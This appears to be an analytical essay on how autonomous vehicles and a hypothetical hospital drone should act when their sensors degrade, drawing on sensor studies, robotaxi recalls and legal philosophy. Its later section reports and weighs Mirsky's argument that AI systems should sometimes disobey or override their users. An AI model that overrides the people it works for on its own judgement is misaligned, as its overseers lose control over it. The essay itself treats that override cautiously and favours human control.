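Lidar can miss an object in fog because the sensor discards the object's echo. A typical lidar unit keeps only the two or three strongest echoes along each laser beam. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, recorded the full signal from a lidar pointed through machine-made fog at cars parked 10 to 20 metres away. In the hardest conditions, the object's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the beams that hit an object. For the other beams, an ordinary unit would have discarded the object's echo before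 any detection software ran, and better software can't recover it unless the sensor also saves the weaker echoes.

Short-wave infrared cameras, unlike thermal cameras, record reflected light just beyond the visible range. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary cameras on paired images from sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy roads. The best system on ordinary images found 76.3% of the objects, and the best on infrared images found 73.2%. The infrared camera did better in particular situations, including glare and water droplets on the windscreen, low contrast, and distant vehicles. It is therefore worth switching to in those situations, even though it performs worse on average.

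*Local Variance-Guided Adaptive Infrared–Thermal Sensor Fusion Framework for Human Target Detection* (Shen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the hospital drone's problem, conducted in simulated firefighting smoke. Near-infrared images alone gave a miss rate of 0.42%, and combining them with thermal images reduced it to 0.11%. These rates are far lower than the 10% in the drone example, but they are probably a poor guide to performance at a new site. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and Shen and colleagues quadrupled the number of images by adding flipped and brightened copies. With 3,772 labelled people in the enlarged set, the improvement amounts to about 12 fewer misses, some of which may come from copies of the same image. None of the four versions they compared used thermal images alone.

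*Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) reports results for two methods of detecting people under trees from the air. An earlier thermal method had an average precision of 92.2% with 2 false alarms, while the new method, which uses visible light, had 80.5% with 18. These results only weakly support using a thermal camera over the pad, because leaves and smoke block a view in different ways.

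### Why error rates don't transfer

A designer who knew only the visual camera's clear-air error rates would expect a loss of 1.29 from using it, but in smoke the true loss is about sixteen times that. Looking up the rates for bad weather may not fix this, because rates sorted by weather can also be misleading.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on two winter driving datasets and found that the detectors got better at detecting cars as snowfall got heavier. Yet filtering the falling snow out of one dataset raised accuracy by 6.72 points on average, so the falling snow was reducing accuracy. The cars in the heavy-snow frames also returned more laser points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on a car makes it larger and more reflective. Judging lidar by the detection scores alone would therefore miss the harm done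 by falling snow.

Something similar probably explains why radar scored higher in fog than in normal weather on K-Radar. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to differences in the labelled cars' positions and distances. The weather label can also be a poor guide to how clear a sensor's view was. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by the state of the camera image and found 21 with a clear view, 28 partly blocked and 9 completely blocked. An error rate for "snow" would average over all the views recorded in snow.

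Simulated weather avoids some of these problems but creates others. *FogDrive* (2026) adds fog to synthetic camera and lidar data at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Its developers added no fog to the radar data because they thought a simulated effect would be an artefact. This is reasonable, but it means the dataset can't show how well radar works in fog.

Test images can also be too similar to training images. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) sorted the 2,898 thermal drone images in the HIT-UAV dataset into 39 blocks, each apparently from one recording session. Every block has images in both the published training and test sets, so a detector may do well on the test partly because it has already trained on nearly the same scene. The paper inferred the blocks from file numbering, but the overlap is still a reason to doubt published miss rates for this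 dataset.

Smoke and fog also affect thermal cameras differently, even though both blind a visual camera. In *The research on infrared radiation affected by smoke or fog*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2024) pointed a thermal camera at a target heated to 35°C in air at 20°C. The camera read about 31.8°C in both clear air and smoke, but only 25.5°C in fog. The target therefore appeared about 12 degrees warmer than its surroundings in smoke, but less than 6 degrees warmer in fog. The
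test used very dense artificial fog at a distance of 0.3 metres, so the figures won't apply directly to an aircraft. The difference still matters when drafting a written exception, because "Use the thermal camera if the visual camera is obscured" would switch the drone to a sensor that works in smoke but may fail in fog.

Finally, the loss formula uses a miss rate per landing, while most tests measure one per image. A drone that takes 50 pictures on its way down may miss a person in 20 of them and still stop in time, or it may miss a motionless person in all 50.

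### When the miss rate is only a range

Suppose the tests show only that the thermal camera's miss rate in smoke is between 5% and 20%. The expected loss from using the camera is then between 3.93 and 11.43, and the loss from always aborting is still 9.50. There are several ways to decide between using the camera and always aborting.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. By that rule the drone should abort, because the expected loss could reach 11.43 with the thermal camera but only 9.50 with aborting. Leonard Savage suggested comparing regrets, meaning how much worse each option could turn out than the best option available. By that rule the drone should use the camera, because its expected loss could exceed that of aborting by at most 1.93, while the expected loss from aborting could exceed the camera's by 5.58. Averaging also favors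 the camera. If every rate in the range is equally likely, the average is 12.5% and the camera's expected loss is 7.68, which is less than the 9.50 from aborting.

The argument for Wald's rule is that the person on the pad bears the risk and never agreed to accept it on the basis of an average. The argument against it is that someone can nearly always imagine a worse miss rate, so a drone that applied the rule consistently might never land. If the miss rate ranged from 5% to 30%, all three methods would lead the drone to abort.

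Narrowing the range of possible miss rates may be easier than settling the philosophical question. The designer only needs to know whether the thermal camera's miss rate is below 16%, not the exact rate. If the camera finds a person in 18 out of 18 staged trials in smoke, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 16%. If it misses one person, the same confidence requires 28 trials in total. The trials have to differ in the people, clothing, positions and smoke, because a thousand frames of one volunteer are closer to one trial than to a thousand. For the same reason, Ikeda and colleagues gave each recording a single difficulty level instead of grading its frames separately.

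### When a second look is worth the delay

After one clear thermal picture in smoke, there is a 0.6% chance that someone is on the pad, so landing immediately has an expected loss of 6.15. If the drone looks again and its errors are independent, the expected loss falls to 2.11, so the second look is worth taking if the loss from the delay is less than about 4, or 40% of the loss from a needless abort.

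The errors on the two looks may well be correlated. If a person is at the same temperature as the concrete, the thermal camera will probably miss them again five seconds later. If more than about three-quarters of missed people would be missed again, the second look makes things worse even if it takes no time, because it adds false alarms and finds few more people. The drone is more likely to detect the person if it moves sideways or descends a little before looking again, so that they appear against a different background.

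If the thermal camera raises an alarm in smoke, taking just one more picture doesn't help, because the drone would have to abort the delivery whatever the picture showed. About three-quarters of these alarms are false, but even if the second picture is clear, there is still a 3.6% chance that someone is there, which is well above the 1% limit. Two clear pictures after the alarm would be enough to continue the delivery if the errors were independent, but the drone should start taking them only if it has time for both.

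The system can also wait for the smoke to clear. If it clears, the visual camera works again and the expected loss falls from 6.43 to 1.29. If there is an even chance of this happening within a minute, waiting that minute is worthwhile as long as the delay itself adds less than about 2.6 to the expected loss.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about whether the cars should use more than one type of sensor. Tesla uses only cameras. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, said that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that cameras already provide enough information, according to a February 2026 post by the social media user Sawyer Merritt, reproduced by Finviz (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that Elon Musk has also called lidar expensive and unnecessary.

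The information argument is somewhat persuasive, since people do drive with their eyes. But people drive badly in fog, which contributes to about 40,000 crashes a year in the United States, according to a figure cited by Ikeda and colleagues. A supporter of cameras could reply that a camera-only car can slow down or stop in fog, as a careful driver does. This is a good reply if the car recognises the fog in time, which is the issue in the US investigation of Tesla.

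Musk extends his complaint about noisy radar by claiming that extra sensors are harmful. Electrek (2025) quotes him as saying that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", or disagreement between sensors. This can happen. For the drone, adding the visual camera raised the loss from 6.43 to 6.83 when the camera found no additional people. *TriNetra*'s results suggest that better weighting can solve much of the problem without removing a sensor. But the weighting depends on the software detecting which sensor has degraded, which is another thing that can fail.

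Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses cameras, lidar and radar together. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, accepts that cameras alone are reasonable for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he argues, in a quote from Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, that the safety of camera-only systems improves quickly at first and then "flattens out way too early" for a car with no driver. His colleague Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI can't fully compensate for inadequate sensing. Waymo found that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but other tests also favor combining sensors. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tested vehicles that share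 sensor data in bad weather. A system using radar and cameras scored higher than every lidar-only system, and the best system combined lidar with radar.

Dolgov also says the different sensors are "not backups to each other", because each supplies something the others lack. This is hard to reconcile with Weast's proposal that each channel should be able to drive the car alone. If the car needs radar to complete its normal picture of the road, it can't count on driving normally when the radar fails. A company that adds sensors to improve the picture still has to show what the car can do after losing one of them.

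Crash records haven't settled the dispute. Electrek (2026) calculates from Tesla's own data that its robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board, and takes this as support for Dolgov. But robotaxi services differ from ordinary driving in their routes, software and crash reporting, as well as their sensors. Thirumalai himself told Fortune that nobody can compare Waymo's system statistically with another, because comparable safety metrics don't exist. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, suspended operations even though it had lidar and radar.

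The drone example suggests that the value of a second type of sensor depends heavily on how well the system detects degradation. A drone with only a visual camera that always recognised smoke and aborted would lose 9.50 per smoky landing, and adding a thermal camera with independent errors would reduce that loss by 5.67. For a drone that never recognised smoke, adding the thermal camera would reduce the loss by 16.65, nearly three times as much. If smoke affects one landing in a thousand, even the larger reduction averages less than 0.02 per landing, and the hospital might reasonably spend its money elsewhere. A fire service, whose drones encounter smoke on most flights, should buy the thermal camera.

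## Choosing whether to continue, ask a person or stop

Once the hospital drone has its best estimate of whether someone is on the pad, it has to act on that estimate. A system with degraded sensing can continue, slow down, restrict its task, ask a person, stop in a safe place, stop at once, or depart from its procedure. These responses are listed in order of how far they are from normal operation, but the more drastic ones aren't always safer. For example, stopping in a traffic lane can be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

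### Continuing and slowing down

Continuing is reasonable if the remaining sensors are good enough for the task. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium expects some cars to finish their trips after a failure because a redundant part takes over, though possibly at a lower speed or only on certain types of road. To judge whether the remaining sensors are good enough, the designer can compare expected losses, as with the drone's cameras.

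Continuing does harm when the software gives too much weight to keeping traffic moving. In November 2025, Waymo corrected a problem of this kind that apparently involved stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the update stopped the software from giving priority to moving out of other vehicles' way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations but no collisions.

Slowing down gives the sensors more time to collect evidence. A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see, which sets a limit on its speed v:

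v × t + v² / 2a ≤ d

Here t is the reaction time, a is the braking rate and d is the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle. Suppose d is 60 metres in fog and t is half a second. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it can travel at up to about 26 metres per second (57 mph). If the road is wet and it can brake at only 4, the limit is 20 metres per second (45 mph). Slowing down is also risky, since a driver behind may not expect it.

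Slowing down is not enough when a hazard is dangerous at any speed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it away. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall all 3,791 affected driving systems.

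The car detected the water, though not with certainty, and the software responded wrongly. Nothing in the recall report shows that a sensor failed. A better sensor might have removed the uncertainty, but the software also needed a safe response for when it remained.

One such response is to set a deadline. With the wet-road figures above, a car needs about 49 metres to stop from 40 mph but only about 15 metres from 20 mph. Slowing to 20 mph lets the car examine the water for another 34 metres or so. If it still can't rule out deep water by the time it is within 15 metres plus some margin, it has to start braking to a stop.

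### Restricting the task

An operator can also keep a system out of the conditions it handles badly and let it work elsewhere. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from fast roads at higher risk of flooding. It could do this quickly because it owns the whole fleet.

Withdrawing a service ahead of trouble requires a good forecast of where and when it will occur, and does harm if the forecast is wrong or if people depend on the service. In May, after the restrictions had taken effect, a heavy downpour stranded another Waymo car in Atlanta, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

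The restrictions were an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the recall report in May. It resumed rides in San Antonio in September, after updating its software to better detect floodwater and adjust routes, and its alerts to react faster to heavy rain. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the service opened to all riders there in October. It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy.

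Knowing when to lift a restriction can also be hard. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software and announced the return to freeways at the end of July, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

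The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The company then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled its 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it still had no final fix.

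A company could set a numerical test before lifting a restriction like this. To be 95% confident that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closed lane in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 varied encounters with closed lanes without a wrong entry. Most of those would have to be in simulation or on test tracks, so the results may not apply to real roads.

### Asking a person

A system that asks for help needs a working link, a person who is free to answer, and a safe place to wait. The person also has to contribute something the machine lacks. A remote operator using the hospital drone's visual camera would get the same blurred grey image as the software, and could offer judgement but no new evidence.

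A nurse standing beside the pad can look. Suppose she misses 1% of people and never raises a false alarm. Asking her then has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 6.43 for relying on the thermal camera, so asking is worthwhile if the delay adds less than about 5.9 to the expected loss.

Asking for help is least dependable when many machines need it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars already had a written exception, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests backed up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars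 pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

The power cut created the same uncertainty for many cars at once, so they all needed help from the same remote staff. Ice can similarly affect every sensor in an identical set at the same time.

#### An invented queue

Suppose remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal day 30 arrive each minute, and nearly every car gets a prompt answer. A blackout then raises the number to 60, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes to reach the front.

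After the surge, if requests fall back to 30 a minute, staff can shorten the queue by only 10 a minute and need another half an hour to clear it. A real queue could grow faster than in this example, because a waiting car can block others, which then request help too.

Hiring 50% more staff or cutting requests by a third would have kept the queue from growing. Staff could also answer requests in order of urgency, starting with any car blocking an ambulance.

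#### What happened on the streets

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Other accounts give more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could presumably stop several times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes at least three. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

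Emergency services also had to wait when they phoned Waymo. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. A California law now requires companies that operate driverless cars to have a person answer first responders within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

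The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also criticises the design in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He says a car arguably shouldn't count as "level 4", the label for cars that handle their own fallback, if it waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. He adds that no car could have received help if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications. A system that asks a person for help therefore also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers.

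#### Waymo's changes

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also revised its emergency plans, improved staffing for major incidents and created a triage system for operational problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representative couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

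The main change moves many dark signals from "ask a person" to "continue". Waymo says the 7,000 crossings took place without incident, which supports the change. If these were independent trials, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 crossings lead to an incident. But a person had confirmed some of the crossings, and the cars probably asked for help at the hardest junctions, so the record is weaker evidence of how safely the cars would cross those junctions without help.

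### Stopping in a safe place

A car that can't finish its trip should usually park out of traffic, which is the preferred minimal risk condition. It needs enough sensing, steering and power to get there. For example, the consortium notes that a car on reserve power in stop-and-go traffic may drain its battery before it reaches the side of the road. The car also has to know what is immediately around it, and a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how much harm a car can do when it doesn't.

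A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the investigators' reports to reconstruct what followed. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It might have dragged her up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because it detected a problem with its own motion, not because it recognised that someone was trapped.

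Degraded sensing contributed to the mistake. The car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving.

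Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if this holds up traffic. At a minimum, it shouldn't move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath it. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may have influenced their design.

A rule to clear the road quickly would have helped during the blackout, but it did serious harm here. The designer can handle both cases by having the car stay still after any contact until a person has checked, and otherwise clear the lane if it can. This rule is fairly robust because the car only has to detect a collision, which Cruise's car did, without working out what kind it was. Its weakness is that a car might stay in a dangerous place after hitting a plastic bag.

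Cruise made a similar change, recalling all 950 of its cars and updating them to remain stationary in such cases, according to Fortune (2023). By then California had suspended its driverless permits, partly because the state believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging when it met regulators. The chief executive resigned and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

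### Stopping at once

Stopping in the lane requires the least from the car, so it is the last resort when most of the sensing is lost, as in the consortium's example of an insect swarm that disables several sensors together. A controlled stop is then better than letting the car roll until it hits something. To stop this way, a car that can travel at 120 km/h has to keep enough reserve power to brake to a standstill from that speed, and it needs a way to stay still after the power runs out.

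A stopped car can cause harm by blocking the way or by being hit by another vehicle. In a letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into emergency scenes, and failed to respond to smoke, flares and traffic cones. The agency told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

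The letter identified no companies or incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions local reports that a Waymo car in Dallas had partly blocked fire engines heading to a burning apartment building. NHTSA objected both to cars that stopped in the way and to cars that kept driving, so developers can't satisfy it with one response to every uncertain situation.

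The harm from stopping also depends on how many other cars stop. One stationary robotaxi is usually a nuisance, but several hundred can close a district to ambulances. A single car can't easily account for this, so the operator has to set a limit for the fleet, such as suspending new trips once the average wait for remote help exceeds one minute. In the hypothetical queue, the wait would reach that limit two minutes into the surge, with 40 requests pending.

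### Aircraft and ships

A car can usually stop within a few seconds and stay where it is, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. It can circle while waiting for fog to clear, but only as long as its fuel lasts. Its fallback is often to keep flying in a simpler way, as in the unreliable-airspeed procedure that could have helped the crew of Air France 447.

The closest a multi-rotor drone can get to stopping in the air is hovering, which drains the battery. The designer can work backwards to find how long it can wait. Suppose the hospital drone has five minutes of battery left when it reaches the pad. It needs one minute to fly to the reserve site and one to land there, and the designer wants one minute to spare, so it can hover over the pad for two minutes. If help takes 7.5 minutes, as in the invented queue, the drone has to request it at least 5.5 minutes before arriving.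 If no answer has come when the two minutes are up, the drone should leave for the reserve site, because waiting longer would reduce its options.

Large ships can float without power but can't stop quickly. International standards for manoeuvrability generally allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop with its engines in full reverse, which is 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship. A stopped ship also drifts with the wind and current, and a ship moving very slowly may not respond to its rudder.

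The international collision regulations include a written exception for degraded sensing. If a ship in fog hears another's fog signal from somewhere ahead, it generally has to slow to the minimum speed at which it can keep its course, and stop completely if necessary. Slowing comes first because a ship that can't steer may become a hazard itself.

### Departing from the procedure

A departure from procedure can be small. Suppose a car's procedure is to stop in its lane whenever several sensors conflict, and the conflict begins while the car is on a railway crossing. Rolling forward another ten metres at walking pace would be a departure, but almost anyone would prefer it to stopping there.

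To depart from procedure safely, a system needs good evidence that every permitted response is worse, and that evidence shouldn't depend on the degraded sensor. The car on the crossing could use a stored map and its wheel sensors to work out where it is, but it would also need some evidence that the next ten metres are clear.

The case for landing the hospital drone by its thermal picture is weaker while the reserve site is open, because the advantage depends on an uncertain miss rate. If smoke also covers the reserve site and the battery is nearly empty, the drone will come down somewhere whatever the procedure allows, and the thermal camera is probably its best guide to where.

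Departing from a standard procedure does harm when the system has misunderstood its situation, and people nearby may be unable to predict what it will do. More freedom to depart probably wouldn't have helped Cruise's car, because the software would still have chosen its action after misclassifying the collision as a side impact. Designers can also remove the need for some departures by writing exceptions in advance. They can do this for railway crossings, which are on maps, but nobody can list every situation that needs an exception.

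## Deciding how much discretion the system should have

However many exceptions the hospital writes for its drone, the drone may face a situation that none of them covers. The hospital can require it to follow the procedure anyway, or it can give the drone discretion to depart from it. Permission to depart is separate from the ability to do so. A drone with a working thermal camera is able to land using the thermal image, but the hospital must still decide whether to allow that.

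Legal philosophers have long argued about how much discretion to allow, mostly for judges and officials. Their arguments may also apply to machines, but would need some adjustments.

### The case for following the rule

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats rules largely as devices for allocating power. A procedure that specifies the visual camera leaves the choice of sensor with the designer, while one that specifies "a suitable sensor" gives that choice to the drone. How strict to make the rule therefore depends on which of them is more likely to choose well. The designer has test results and plenty of time but can't see the pad. The drone has some view of the pad, but it has little time to choose and no record of why the procedure specifies one camera.

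Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, from the same year, uses the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. The owner wants to spare customers annoyance, but the rule also keeps out quiet dogs and does nothing about noisy people. A waiter who ignored the sign and judged each dog by its behaviour would do better, provided he judged well. If he often misjudged, the restaurant would do better to enforce the rule despite its flaws.

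The rule makes the drone rely on a blurred picture in smoke. A drone with discretion can avoid this, but it can also switch cameras by mistake in clear air, where the other camera is worse, perhaps because its software took a dirty lens for smoke. Following the rule is better on average if these mistaken switches would do more harm than relying on the blurred picture in smoke. The rule can still be wrong in particular cases, and someone lying on the smoky pad would have good reason to object to it.

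Predictability is the other traditional argument for rules. Schauer sets it aside because he thinks people often overstate it, but the argument looks stronger at sea, where each ship has to plan around what the others will do.

On 29 August 2020, the ships *FMG Sydney* and *MSC Apollo* collided off the Chinese port of Tianjin. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024) analyses the English court case that followed. When two ships are on crossing courses, the collision regulations require one to keep clear and the other to hold its course and speed. *Apollo* had to keep clear, but it turned left several times until it was on course to pass in front of *Sydney*. The master of *Sydney* kept assuming that *Apollo* would obey the rules and pass behind, and the court found that he wasn't negligent to assume this.

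*Apollo* had proposed over the radio that the ships pass on the other side, and its lawyers argued that they would not have collided if *Sydney* had agreed and turned the other way. The court rejected this argument because it would have put a private agreement above the rules. An American court had warned in 1958 that navigation would become "a game of bluff" if a ship had to guess whether others would obey the rules.

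How much predictability matters for the drone depends on what other people rely on. Nurses on the pad rely on the drone's check, but they probably don't know or care which camera it uses. Switching cameras therefore barely affects how predictable the drone is to them, although using a less reliable check would still betray their trust. Landing in the staff car park would make the drone less predictable, because nobody there expects it.

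### The case for judgement

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the classic argument for leaving room for judgement in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and so haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When the toy car turns up, somebody has to weigh the child's fun against the peace of the park for the first time.

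The second handicap matters more for the drone, because the hospital may never have decided how much risk to a person on the pad it would accept to get blood to a patient who will otherwise die. The meaning of "visual camera" is clear even when there is smoke, but if the hospital never weighed those risks, a drone that follows the text to the letter isn't carrying out the hospital's decision about this case.

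But Hart was writing about courts. A judge hears both sides, usually after the event, and a higher court can correct the result. His argument shows that somebody has to make a fresh choice in an unforeseen case, but not that the drone should make it. If there is time to ask a doctor how urgently the patient needs the blood, the doctor is much better placed to make the choice.

The computer scientist Reuth Mirsky argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) that designers have made cooperative AI systems too obedient, and that a good teammate sometimes has to refuse an instruction. Her model is the guide dog, which stays where it is if its blind handler tells it to go forward when a car is coming.

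Mirsky adopts a five-step account of how a machine could do this, from earlier work with Peter Stone:

1. The machine holds standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the handler plans to achieve that.
4. It checks the plan against both sets of objectives.
5. If they conflict, it mediates, which can mean proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command.

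The drone's standing objective is to avoid hurting anyone, and its immediate objective is to deliver the blood. The plan is to check the pad with the visual camera and then descend, but in smoke this no longer protects people on the pad. The drone could tell the operator that the visual camera is useless and propose using the thermal one. This would be a good use of judgement, and the drone would not yet have disobeyed anyone.

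There are reasons to doubt that the guide dog example supports much more than this. One is that trainers taught the dog to refuse. Mirsky considers a similar objection, that a programmed refusal isn't genuine disobedience, and replies that the machine is still disobeying its user, whatever its developers intended. That reply is fair when the machine refuses a user's command, but developers usually write the procedure too, so a refusal they built in is closer to a written exception than to a departure from the procedure.

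The dog also has better information than the person it disobeys. Mirsky thinks machines that override people are most common in navigation partly because navigation offers "reliable real-time sensory data", along with clear goals and well-defined rules. Degraded sensing makes that data less reliable. The drone's thermal picture may still give it information the operator lacks, but there is less reason to trust its judgment over the operator's than to trust the dog's over the person's.

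Finally, some kinds of disobedience are far more ambitious than others. Mirsky ranks them on a scale adapted from the levels of vehicle automation:

| Level of autonomy | What disobedience would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing intentional | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty |
| 1: support | Helping without being asked | A grammar checker corrects an error the user dismissed |
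| 2: occasional | Ignoring an instruction | A guide dog refuses to cross |
| 3: limited | Taking control for a time | A guide dog pulls its handler around an obstacle |
| 4: full, under constraints | Breaking a constraint | A car speeds because a passenger is having a medical crisis |
| 5: full | Rejecting the mission | A farm-management system changes what the farm is for |

A drone that refuses to land in smoke is at level 2. One that lands using only its thermal camera, against its procedure, breaks a constraint, which is level 4. Mirsky writes that disobedience at level 4 and above is uncommon in current systems because the technology cannot yet support the deliberation it needs. So even a leading advocate of disobedient machines gives the hospital little reason to allow that landing now.

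Mirsky also suggests that researchers start in fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving on to areas like law enforcement. They should define clearly where a machine may act on its own, and human designers should keep ultimate control. An attacker could also exploit a machine's capacity to disobey and turn it against the machine's own safeguards, so that capacity needs a second layer of protection.

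### Writing the exceptions in advance

A designer can take a middle position by listing the situations in which the procedure is likely to fail and writing a response for each. The hospital's procedure could have the drone use the thermal camera in smoke and fly to the reserve site in fog. The designer makes these choices in advance, using test results, and the hospital can tell its staff about them. For any situation on the list, this answers most of Hart's objection to rules without giving the drone a choice it might get wrong.

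One drawback is that every exception needs a trigger, and triggers sometimes activate in the wrong conditions, such as in fog instead of smoke. Exceptions also interact. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and nobody is likely to test them all. An exception that makes the drone wait for smoke to clear could easily conflict with one that makes it land when the battery is low.

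The designer can shorten the list with a catch-all exception, such as "in any other situation, fly to the reserve site". This gives the drone a response to cases that nobody foresaw. It works well as long as the drone can recognise that its situation isn't on the list, reach the reserve site and land there. Discretion then matters only where the procedure, the listed exceptions and the catch-all would all do serious harm, such as when there is smoke over both sites and the battery is almost empty.

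Another compromise draws on Schauer's description of legal rules as having "presumptive but non-conclusive force", which means that people normally follow them but can set them aside for especially strong reasons. A designer could build a similar presumption into the drone as a safety margin. With the earlier losses, switching to the thermal camera reduces the expected loss once the probability of smoke exceeds 21%. If the drone may switch only when doing so reduces the expected loss by at least 5, the probability has to reach about 49%.

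The margin makes the drone wait in some cases where switching would have been better, but it gives some protection against errors in the drone's estimates. Those errors are likely to be worst when the sensors are degraded.

### Testing the positions with the drone's losses

How accurate does the drone's judgement have to be for discretion to pay? Suppose the hospital lets the drone switch to the thermal camera whenever its software detects smoke. The alternative is to use the visual camera every time. Let:

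- s be the share of landings with smoke
- r be the share of smoky landings on which the drone recognises the smoke and switches
- w be the share of clear landings on which it switches wrongly

Each correct switch reduces the expected loss by 14.05, and each wrong one increases it by 3.67. Averaged over all landings, discretion therefore gains s × r × 14.05 and loses (1 − s) × w × 3.67. It is better than always using the visual camera if the gain is larger:

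s × r × 14.05 > (1 − s) × w × 3.67

Solving for w gives the highest rate of wrong switches that the hospital can tolerate:

w < (s × r × 14.05) / ((1 − s) × 3.67)

If smoke occurs on 10% of landings and the drone recognises 80% of it, the limit is (0.10 × 0.80 × 14.05) / (0.90 × 3.67), or about 34%. Discretion would still help on average if the drone switched wrongly in a third of clear landings. If smoke occurs on only 1% of landings, the limit falls to about 3%.

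The table shows what happens to a drone that recognises 80% of smoke and switches wrongly on 5% of clear landings:

| Landings with smoke | Limit on wrong switches | Loss, always visual | Loss, with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 3.20 | 2.24 |
| 1% | 3.1% | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.30 | 1.48 |

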